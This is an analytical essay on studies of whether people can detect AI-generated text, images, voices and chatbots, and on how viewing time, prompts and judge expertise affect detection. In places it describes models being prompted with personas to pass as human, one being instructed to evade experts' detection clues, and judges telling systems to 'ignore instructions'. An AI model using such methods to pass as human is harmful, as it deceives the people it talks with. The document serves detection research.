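People achieved most of what they could within one second. If we convert d′ into evidence as in the previous section (d′²/2), visitors had about 0.7 nats after one second and 1.4 after twenty, so twenty times the viewing time gave them only twice the evidence. In Barnett and Besiroglu's theory, evidence arrives at a steady average rate. That might be true for a judge who sees one new picture after another, but it is clearly not true for someone who keeps looking at the same picture.

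The discrimination time for these images therefore depends heavily on the accuracy the experimenter asks for. It is somewhere between one and five seconds for 75% accuracy, but the average visitor doesn't reach 90% at any viewing time.

Extra time helped with generated images for longer than it helped with photographs. This makes sense because a long look can reveal a flaw that shows an image is generated, while a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real. Results also varied widely between images. Visitors correctly identified one generated image 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty. The share of generated images on which they did no better than guessing fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty, and removing the time limit didn't lower it further.

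To find out what people missed, Kamali and colleagues labelled the flaws in the 218 generated images that visitors had identified as generated less than 80% of the time. They compared three common kinds of flaw. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and overlong necks. Stylistic flaws include waxy skin and a cinematic look. Functional flaws are objects that couldn't work or make no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.

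Extra viewing time helped people most with functional flaws. Accuracy on images with these flaws was 55% at one second, compared with 59% for anatomical and 60% for stylistic flaws. With unlimited time, it improved by 18%, compared with 11% for each of the other two kinds. Kamali and colleagues suggest that functional flaws are often away from the main subject and that noticing them requires some familiarity with the object. Visitors' comments fit this explanation. About 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional problems, although functional flaws were slightly more common in the labelled images.

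These results apply to selected images. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that didn't look artificial at first glance. They then excluded from their analysis any image that more than 90% of answers got right. This removed images with obvious flaws, so it probably makes extra viewing time look more useful than it would be for a generator's ordinary output. In a second phase, they generated new images from 39 of the same prompts and kept them all. The original images had been harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. The generators date from 2024, so the percentages will probably become outdated sooner than the shape of the curve.

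### Longer reading, lower accuracy

The best-known data on reading time come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The researchers gave eight models of different sizes the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had them write articles of about 200 words to match. About 80 people per model read a mix of human and machine articles and rated how likely each was to be machine-written. A ninth group read articles from a deliberately bad model, to check that participants were paying attention.

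Readers were right 86% of the time with the bad model, 76% with the smallest of the eight and 52% with the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. Accuracy generally fell towards chance as the models grew, although it was lower with the second-smallest model (61%) than with the next one up (68%). Readers also spent more time per article as the models grew. The researchers took this as support for their main finding, since readers did worse despite trying harder.

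That interpretation is reasonable, but the extra time adds little support for it. The experimenters varied the model and measured both accuracy and reading time as outcomes, so harder articles could easily have caused both changes. The largest model's articles were also about 15% longer than the smallest's, which may account for some of the extra time. We can't tell from the data how accurate readers would have been if they had been required to read for twice or half as long.

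A follow-up came closer to controlling the time. It used articles of about 500 words, shown in three parts at 30-second intervals to encourage close reading. Readers were again right 52% of the time with the largest model. The experiment was too small to show whether longer text helps. If evidence had grown in proportion to length, as the theory assumes, accuracy would have risen only from 52% to about 53%, which is well inside the 95% confidence interval of 48% to 57%.

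### Why self-chosen time misleads

Self-chosen times can be badly misleading, as two recent studies with opposite results show. In *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants, 49 of whom were deaf or hard of hearing, watched short videos of people talking. Half the clips were deepfakes, in which software had altered the face, the voice or both. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked. They were right 93.2% of the time when they watched once, 85.7% after one replay, 79.2% after two, 72.3% after three and 64.8% after four or more.

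Replaying a clip almost certainly didn't make people worse at judging it. Suppose people judge 95% of easy clips correctly after one viewing and 97% after three, and 55% of hard clips correctly after one viewing and 65% after three. Replaying helps with both kinds, but if people watch the easy clips once and the hard ones three times, the recorded accuracy will be 95% after one viewing and 65% after three.

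Other results in the study support this explanation. Individual participants tended to be less accurate on the clips they replayed more, but those who replayed a lot were not reliably less accurate overall than those who replayed little. Confidence also fell with replays, from 4.7 out of 5 on clips watched once to 3.3 on those replayed at least four times, so people evidently replayed the clips they were unsure about.

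Deaf participants replayed clips with a real picture and a fake voice 2.6 times on average, twice as often as hearing participants, but identified only 41% of them, compared with 90% for hearing participants. The only evidence was in the sound, and Pasternak and colleagues suggest that the deaf participants kept searching the picture for it. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern for a judge with no usable clue. Someone who looked only at replay counts would conclude that these fakes needed careful study, but no amount of study would have given these viewers the evidence they needed.

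Slower judgements of news texts were more accurate. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people, who rated short news texts for origin and for whether the news was real or fake. The median judgement took 34 seconds. Judgements made within that time were right about origin 47.8% of the time, and slower ones were right 56.4% of the time. For real versus fake news, the figures were 67.3% and 74.1%.

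Loth and colleagues call the fast origin judgements "below chance", but their accuracy of 47.8% is within ordinary sampling error of 50% for about 1,200 judgements. They suggest that websites might slow readers down, for instance with a short compulsory wait, but acknowledge that their data don't show this would work. The slower readers may just have been more conscientious. Some of the fast answers probably came from people who hardly read the text, which is less likely when a researcher is in the room asking for reasons, as in Pasternak and colleagues' study. Because careless judges lower the accuracy of fast answers and difficult items lower that of slow ones, the direction of the overall pattern depends on which is more common in the sample.

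Only an experimenter who sets the time can separate these explanations. Kamali and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that making people look at an image for five seconds instead of one would help them. There is no equally good evidence that making people wait before judging a news article would help. The benefit may also be small if the articles give readers few clues to their origin. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 readers gave human and machine texts almost identical ratings for origin. That study comes from the same project as Loth and colleagues' study, so the two aren't independent.

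Accuracy may also fall during long sessions. Loth and colleagues found that people's accuracy on fake news fell from 71% over their first ten texts to 61% over texts 21 to 30, while their accuracy on origin stayed at about 56%. They consider the result tentative because people dropped out along the way, and those who stayed may have been different. If it is right, people check less accurately in one continuous hour than in sixty separate minutes, and total judging time won't reflect the difference.

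### Voices and growing suspicion

Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the largest recent study of fake voices. In the game, 1,768 people judged real recordings and synthetic speech from 138 systems. Players could replay each clip freely, but the published data don't include replays or listening times. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed from an earlier round in 2021 (72.9% then, 71.2% now), while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

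Players were worse at telling fake speech from real in 2026 than in 2021, with d′ falling from about 1.2 to 0.9. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis and have become more suspicious of everything. The first claim doesn't follow, because greater suspicion alone should make listeners catch more fakes as well as reject more real speech. The 2026 players rejected 36% of real speech. With the 2021 sensitivity, they would also have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. The fakes may have improved, although the two rounds also used different recordings and the game showed players the harder systems more often. Without listening times, we can't tell whether the 2026 players also worked harder.

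### Where people look

Eye tracking records in more detail how judges spend their time. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, recorded the gaze of 40 people watching five-second clips, such as a match going into a glass of water. Half the clips were real and half came from Veo 3.1, a Google video generator released in October 2025. Each person watched 20 clips normally and then judged another 20, with an average accuracy of 66.4%.

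When people were looking for signs of AI, they moved their eyes over larger areas of the generated clips and paused for less time at each point. However, their gaze was almost the same for real and generated clips, and differed more according to whether they believed a clip was real. People who mistook a generated clip for a real one paused at more points in it than people who identified it correctly. Shi and colleagues think these people were searching for something wrong and decided the clip was real when they didn't find it. In one clip, a tennis ball gradually changes from green to brown while an orange ball rolls quickly past. People who missed the change spent more of their time looking elsewhere.

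Everyone had the same five seconds, so the difference was in how people used the time. Effort, at least as measured by eye movements, can therefore be highest in the judges who fail. This result also complicates the proposal in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) to use gaze as an additional measure of a generated video's realism, because if gaze mostly follows belief, it may add little to asking viewers what they think.

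*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers looked longer at AI-written text than at human text. In another experiment, readers could barely tell the two apart, but software trained on their eye movements and bodily responses could predict which kind they were reading. People may react to differences they can't consciously use. A simpler possibility is that the AI texts had, for example, longer words or sentences, which would change how people read them regardless of their origin.

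### Seeing a flaw and knowing a fact

Controlled viewing times are useful for measuring how quickly people notice a flaw they can see, and which flaws they miss when they hurry. They are much less useful for checking whether the content is right. Some of the functional flaws in Kamali and colleagues' images are mistakes in a sense, since a guitar with slack strings can't be played. But a flawless picture of a politician under arrest would pass every such test even if the arrest never happened.

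Of all GPT-3's articles, readers had the most trouble recognizing one about a planned split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. Only 12% of those who gave an opinion identified it correctly. The article is fluent but gets the church's history backwards. It states that in 1968 about a tenth of the denomination left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodist Church that year to form the United Methodist Church.

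*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* mentions factual errors as a possible clue to machine writing, because the model had no access to the facts behind the titles. Readers could use this clue only if they already knew the facts, since they were told not to look anything up. Someone who knew Methodist history could have caught the error in seconds. Other readers would have needed about a minute with an encyclopaedia, and spending longer on the article would not have helped them.

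## Live conversations of different lengths

Judges in a conversation can ask for more evidence when they need it, so extra time should help them more than it helps someone rereading a finished article. The length of time a chatbot can talk before people recognise it therefore looks like a natural score. Bloggers have informally proposed such scores. One would count the bytes that an interrogator has to exchange with a chatbot, on average, before identifying it. If the chatbot has the same small probability *m* of being identified in every exchange, it lasts 1/*m* exchanges on average, so halving *m* doubles its score. A person who took in 50 bits a second for 80 years would receive about 16 gigabytes, which sets an upper limit on the scale because nobody could live long enough to identify a chatbot with a higher score.

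### Survival curves for chatbots

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, turned this idea into a working method for the chatbots of the time. They had chatbots talk to each other in pairs, starting each conversation from a real opening, and collected 45 conversations per pair. They cut these into segments, usually the first two, three and five exchanges, where an exchange is one turn from each speaker. Paid annotators read a segment and marked each speaker as "bot", "human" or "unsure". Some of the conversations were between people, so that annotators wouldn't assume every speaker was a bot. No annotator judged more than one segment of the same conversation.

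A more direct method would be to let annotators read on and mark the point where they felt sure. Deriu and colleagues tried this but gave it up because the annotators behaved too erratically. Fixing the lengths solved that problem, but then nobody observed the moment of detection. If an annotator marks a chatbot as "bot" after five exchanges, the decisive slip may have come in any of the five. If the annotator marks it as "human" or "unsure", the observation is censored at five exchanges.

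To see how to get a survival curve from such data, suppose 120 annotators judge the same chatbot, 40 at each conversation length.

| Exchanges shown | Marked "bot" | Share not marked "bot" | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 of 40 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 22 of 40 | 45% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 47.5% |

The raw share of annotators who failed to spot the bot rises from 45% after three exchanges to 50% after five. A true survival curve can't rise, because a chatbot that an annotator has recognised after three exchanges stays recognised. The rise must be due to chance, so the statistician pools the two groups and uses the combined share, 38 of 80 or 47.5%, for both. The curve falls below 50% between the second and third exchanges, so the median detection time lies between them.

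The Kaplan–Meier method would give wrong estimates here because it requires the time of each detection. If we assumed that every detection came at the end of its segment, the method would give survival of 90%, 65% and 33% after two, three and five exchanges. The first figure is too high because some annotators who read longer segments would have spotted the bot after two exchanges. The last is too low because half of the annotators who read five exchanges were fooled throughout, and the method would treat them as half of those still fooled after three.

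The estimated curve also tests the assumption behind the bloggers' score. If *m* is constant, a chatbot that goes unrecognised for two exchanges 70% of the time should go unrecognised for five about 41% of the time. If the curve levels off instead, some judges might never recognise the chatbot, and the average length of conversation would not be meaningful.

Deriu and colleagues ranked chatbots both by these curves and by how often each one seemed more human than its partner. The two rankings agreed except for one pair of chatbots that were statistically tied. A stable ranking required between 33 and a little over 40 conversations per pair. The method also took little human time, since reading a segment took 18 to 26 seconds on average, while holding a conversation with a chatbot took between two and four minutes.

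They then used a Cox model to find out what gives a chatbot away. The model concerns the hazard, which is the chance that a judge who hasn't yet spotted the bot will do so at the next exchange. It multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature of the conversation:

*h*(*k*) = *h*₀(*k*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃)

Here *k* is the number of exchanges, and the three *x* values record whether the annotator thought the chatbot was better than its partner (1), equal (0) or worse (−1) at making sense, being specific and writing fluently. If β for making sense were −0.7, a chatbot that made more sense than its partner would have about half the baseline hazard, and one that made less sense would have about double.

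Making sense mattered for most of the chatbots, but being specific hardly did. Fluency had a significant effect in all three collections of dialogues for the weakest system, a small model that Deriu and colleagues had deliberately undertrained. These are associations, and the influence may partly run the other way, because annotators rated the features after deciding who was a bot. Once they had called a speaker a bot, they may have been inclined to find its remarks less sensible.

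The curves also count false alarms as detections. Annotators sometimes marked real people as bots, so a person's curve would fall too, and the useful measure is the gap between that curve and the chatbot's. Each conversation was between two bots and lasted at most five exchanges, with no person asking questions to expose them.

### The two-minute game

Players did try in *Human or Not?*, the online game from which Liu estimated the slowdown factor. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report that over 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Each chat lasted two minutes, and players had 20 seconds to send each message of at most 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages.

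The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. The developers used prompts to give them names, jobs and personalities, and often to make them misspell words. They also delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing and had some bots leave the chat when insulted. Players identified bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a bias towards guessing "human". Many players pretended to be bots for fun, which probably made real people harder to identify.

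Accuracy depended on what players talked about. In conversations where someone commented on spelling, players recognised the bot only 55% of the time, presumably because they took its deliberate mistakes as proof that it was human. In conversations about geopolitical conflicts, they recognised it 68% of the time. Questions about religion, personal opinions and relationships made almost no difference.

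The game is now mainly of historical interest, as the first test of this kind with millions of judgements. Every chat had the same time limit, so the results don't show how chatting for three or ten minutes would have affected the judgements.

### Five minutes and fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested conversations of two lengths. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which was the person. The main test had a five-minute limit. In it, 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

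The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they supplied background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. With the basic prompt, the figures were 36% and 38%.

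Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak imitation. Judges mistook ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o with the basic prompt (21%). Some did so because ELIZA seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI system.

These results fulfil Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Even when the models were not given the persona, judges were right 64% of the time about GPT-4.5 and 62% of the time about LLaMa.

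GPT-4.5's 73% is harder to interpret, because judges who noticed no difference between it and a person would have chosen it half the time. Reversing every verdict would have made the judges right in 73% of games, so they were responding to a real difference but misinterpreting it. More evidence of the same kind would make such judges more confident in their mistakes, and they might never reach 75% accuracy, however long the conversation.

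Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never beat real people at seeming human, and that if one does, the experiment was badly run. Jones and Bergen have a good answer, which is that people differ in how human they seem to strangers, so one person could also beat most others. The real people in these games were given no advice about playing a slangy 19-year-old, and might have done better with it.

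For the longer test, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific participants and made every game last the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often judges thought each system was the human.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
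| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Only LLaMa and ELIZA took part at both lengths, so the difference between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% doesn't show that longer conversations make AI systems easier to identify. GPT-5 may be worse at playing this character.

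LLaMa's overall figure was 56% at both lengths, but the five-minute test included undergraduates, who were harder to fool, and the 15-minute test did not. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's figure was 9 points lower in the longer test, and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but together they suggest that judges in the longer test were about 10 points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats games with the same judge as independent and because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two lengths. After 15 minutes, judges who faced LLaMa were still right only 44% of the time.

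Comparing longer and shorter games within the five-minute test is less informative, because judges could stop early. In longer games, judges were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably arose because judges who recognised it at once had no reason to continue. In the 15-minute test, where nobody could stop early, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

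The way judges spent their time may explain why longer conversations didn't help them more. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the system to ignore its instructions, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. A persona prompt prepares a model well for small talk, so ten more minutes of it may give judges little extra evidence.

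### Tests with other rules

Rahimov and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they made several changes at once. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for Jones and Bergen's LLaMa. In their simple test, each judge chatted for two minutes with one partner, always the AI system, and received 50 cents whatever they answered. In the enhanced test, each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and the AI system side by side. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both the judge and the human partner earned another 50 cents if the judge was right.

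Without a persona prompt, accuracy was 68% in the simple test (28 of 41) and 93% in the enhanced one (27 of 29). With a persona prompt, it was 44% (18 of 41) and 71% (22 of 31). Rahimov and colleagues suggest that AI systems become less able to pass as human as a conversation goes on. They may be right, but their experiment can't show that length caused the difference, because the enhanced test also offered a direct comparison with a person, screened out inattentive participants and gave the human partner a reason to help the judge.

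The percentages also measure different things. The simple test contained no people, so a participant who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. In the enhanced test, participants had to choose between two partners, so guessing would have scored 50% on average. Tests with one speaker at a time can also mislead in the other direction. *Human or Machine? (2026)*, a test in which listeners judge one speaker in a spoken dialogue, treats a success rate above 50% as evidence that people can't tell a system from a human. Listeners who call almost everyone human would also produce that result.

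Jones and Bergen's main test and the enhanced test both lasted five minutes and used two partners. Prolific judges in Jones and Bergen's test were right 35% of the time against LLaMa with a persona, while judges in the enhanced test were right 71% of the time against a smaller Llama with a persona. The smaller model could account for all of this difference. Conversations averaged about 14 messages in the enhanced test and eight in Jones and Bergen's, so a five-minute limit doesn't fix how much evidence a judge receives.

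Rahimov and colleagues cite two other tests as evidence that longer conversations help judges. Restrepo's judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp conversations, which lasted about seven minutes each. Temtsin and colleagues (2025) ran a three-party test with no time limit, and participants identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Only one participant got it wrong, which implies a sample of about 30 to 40.

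A later test without a time limit had the opposite result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish-language games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Each participant judged one conversation while acting as respondent in another, so they spent part of that time answering someone else's questions.

| Test | Length | AI system | Quiz and bonus for accuracy | Result |
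|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, Prolific | 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | no | 35% right |
| Jones and Bergen, Prolific | 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | no | 44% right |
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced | 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | yes | 71% right |
| Restrepo | about 7 minutes | ChatGPT-4 | no | 9 of 10 right |
| Temtsin and colleagues | no limit | GPT-4 Turbo | no | 97% right |
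| *Cultural Competence in Context* | 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 | gift cards by raffle | system passed |

Length alone clearly doesn't determine the result. The two tests without a time limit differed in model generation, language and procedure, and any of these differences might explain why one system failed and the other passed. Temtsin and colleagues' result is good evidence that careful judges could recognise GPT-4 Turbo in that setting, but someone would have to run the same test with a time limit to find out whether the unlimited time was the reason.

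### Reading instead of asking

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo et al., 2025) did vary the length of discussions while keeping everything else the same, though its judges could only read the discussions, not take part. Participants saw two versions of a Reddit discussion side by side, one real and one in which a language model had written every comment. Both versions had the same number of comments (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16), and the researchers told the models to match the length of each original comment. The 203 participants made 1,205 comparisons and picked the real discussion 61% of the time.

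Length had no significant effect overall. Eight comments was the only length at which readers did significantly better than with one, and with 16 they did about as well as guessing. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that longer discussions give readers more clues at first but eventually tire them out. This is possible, but one significant result in five comparisons could also be due to chance.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the theory that evidence builds up steadily. If it did, someone who was right 55% of the time with one comment should be right about 69% of the time with 16. The study had about 200 comparisons at each length, so a rise that large would probably have shown up. Either the later comments contained few new clues or readers stopped paying attention to them.

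Judges who ask the questions have an advantage over those who only read. Researchers gave transcripts of Turing tests to people who hadn't taken part, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human readers and the models were less accurate than the original judges, and were right less than half the time overall. The original judges, the readers and the models all identified the most convincing version of GPT-4 as human more often than they did real people.

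A transcript contains every word the original judge saw, so an ideal judge would lose almost nothing by reading it instead of asking the questions. The advantage of asking must therefore come from how people use the evidence. Someone who asks a question has a doubt to settle and some idea of how a human would answer, while a reader may not even realise that the question was a test. Readers may also be less involved. If the advantage of asking is general, survival times from Deriu and colleagues' method are longer than the same chatbots would achieve against someone questioning them.

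### Whose detection time is it?

Jones and Bergen's tests allow a rough comparison of how much different factors matter. Each row of the table changes one factor and keeps the others about the same.

| What changes | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 receives the persona prompt | 64% | 27% |
| GPT-4.5 replaces GPT-4o, both with the basic prompt | 79% | 64% |
| Prolific workers replace undergraduates (LLaMa, persona) | 55% | 35% |
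| 15 minutes replace 5 (LLaMa, persona, Prolific) | 35% | 44% |

The prompt made the biggest difference, although it didn't change the model itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. So a poor result with the basic prompt doesn't show that a model can't pass for a person. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, and a better one may well exist. A detection time measured with one prompt is therefore closer to a minimum for the model than to a fixed property of it.

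Nobody has yet measured the effect of incentives separately. Rahimov and colleagues' bonus came with a quiz, a longer conversation and a cooperative partner, so it may account for much of their improvement or none of it. An experimenter could measure the effect cheaply by giving all judges five minutes with the same model and offering a random half a bonus.

Detection time can also change while the model, its prompt and the rules stay the same. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of how humans and AI systems behave, and that these ideas change quickly. Slang and lower-case typing helped models pass as human partly because people expected AI systems to be polite and correct. Once enough people have met chatbots that write this way, the same persona may give a model away within a few messages.

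## How the judge's skill changes the result

The undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's study were harder to fool than the online workers who took the same test, and other groups of readers differ far more. One group can do no better than chance at identifying AI-written articles that another group recognizes easily. Researchers who recruited different judges have reached opposite conclusions about text from the same model.

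### Training that takes minutes

The belief that people can't recognise AI text comes largely from Clark, August and colleagues' *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). They recruited 780 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker judged whether a human or a machine had written each of five passages, which were stories, local news or recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from its successor, GPT-3. They called about two-thirds of the passages in the GPT-3 test human, and felt certain about half of their answers. Their reasons mostly concerned spelling, grammar and style, but they disagreed about whether the same features indicated a human or a machine.

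Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's passages. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice passages with explained answers, and 53% after three practice pairs. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant when Clark and colleagues looked at stories, news and recipes separately. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) still cites the 55% as evidence that training doesn't close the gap. But no worker saw more than six labelled texts, so the experiment is weak evidence of what longer training could do.

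Longer practice helps if people are told whether each answer was right. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 254 Czech speakers could tell human writing from the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, with one passage from each source. A randomly chosen group, who learned after each pair whether they had been right, averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the others. The fitted trend for the group with feedback rose from about 53% on the first pair to about 75% on the last, while the group without feedback didn't improve.

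Without feedback, participants did worst when they felt most confident, scoring below 50%. Many seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one. The odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when the human text was more readable as when it wasn't, and feedback reduced that ratio to about three.

Repetition alone may teach people very little. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants judged 500 texts in ten genres with about 59% accuracy. The learning effect was only 0.1% to 0.2%.

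### Five readers who were rarely wrong

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five freelancers to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half using the same titles. Four of the freelancers rarely used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 52% of the human ones as AI, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, misjudged two of the 60 articles.

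Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like that by recruiting ten freelancers with experience of editing AI text and giving them five articles that most of the first group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those then got at least 54 of the 60 right. These four and the original editor became the study's experts. They were native English speakers from South Africa, Britain and the United States who worked as editors, proofreaders, writers or teachers, and they received no training or feedback.

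The title is a slight overstatement. Six of the ten recruits often used language models for writing and still didn't qualify, although the five-article test was too short and too hard to show that they were poor judges. The study measures, as intended, how well the best readers from such a search can do. The first batch of articles also served as the qualifying test, so the experts' scores on it are probably slightly inflated, but the other four batches were new to them.

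The experts judged 300 articles in all, half of them human. This table gives their accuracy, calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates.

| Source of the AI articles | Average expert | Best expert | Worst expert | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
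| o1-pro | 88% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 83% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| All 300 articles | 91% | 96% | 79% | 99.7% |

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence. This didn't help them pass as human-written, and the experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary even more often. In a more serious attempt, called humanising, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to avoid everything in it.

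Much of the decline in the last two batches came from one expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This expert recognised 93% of the paraphrased articles as AI-written, but only 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones.

About 53% of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, 24% originality and 22% quotations. The non-experts looked at some of the same things but often misread them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI and correct grammar as a sign of a person. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than the models do. One expert noticed that the models reused names, and about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude featured someone called Emily or Sarah.

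An expert took five to seven and a half minutes to judge an article, including the time to highlight clues and write a paragraph of explanation. Experts earned $2 per article, or $2.82 with bonuses. A verdict from all five cost about $14 and took about half an hour of expert time.

### Which kind of expertise counts

Knowing a text's subject doesn't seem to be enough to tell whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies that test this skill, describes one in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery had trouble telling AI-written abstracts in their own field from real ones. Subject knowledge matters much more for finding flaws.

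Experience with language models helps more, but not for every language and type of text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models to tell human from machine text in their native languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% over nine languages, but ranged from close to 100% on Chinese questions and answers to 51% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and about 50% on Arabic tweets. Most of the tests showed a human text and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one alone.

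How often people use AI is a poor predictor of how well they recognise AI text. Milička and colleagues found no relation between the two, and one of Russell and colleagues' four unsuccessful freelancers used AI daily, though not for writing. People who edit AI text may do better because they know which drafts came from a model, which regularly gives them labelled examples, much like the feedback in Milička and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

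### The average judge, the best judge and the panel

In Russell and colleagues' results, judges averaged 91% accuracy, the best judge reached 96% and a panel reached 99.7%. The corresponding error rates are 9%, 4% and 0.3%, so the apparent risk of a mistake varies about thirtyfold depending on which figure is reported.

The gain from a panel comes from mistakes cancelling out. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

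0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

If each judge is right 80% of the time overall, but one text in ten fools all five and their errors on the rest are independent, the majority is right only 89% of the time. If all their mistakes fall on the same fifth of the texts, the panel is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. A panel can also be worse than a single judge, since a majority of five independent judges who are each right 45% of the time is right only 41% of the time.

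Judges seldom make mistakes independently, because they read the same text and often start with the same beliefs. If most readers expect human writing to be easier to read, a clear and simple text from a model will mislead most of them. Similar training can have the same effect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with master's-level training in creative writing agreed with one another about style far more than 516 general readers did (0.58 against 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Either shared skill or shared prejudice could produce such agreement.

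Russell and colleagues' panel seems to be an exception. The majority vote got one of the 300 articles wrong, and we would expect about 1.3 if the five experts had erred independently at their own rates in each batch. Russell and colleagues credit the variety of clues the experts used, since one watched for names, another for unnatural quotations and another for how the article flowed. In the article the majority got wrong, three experts who had concentrated on vocabulary and sentence structure didn't find enough evidence in either to call it AI-written. One mistake is too few to rule out some dependence between the experts' errors, and a panel of five people who had all learned from the same guidebook might have done worse.

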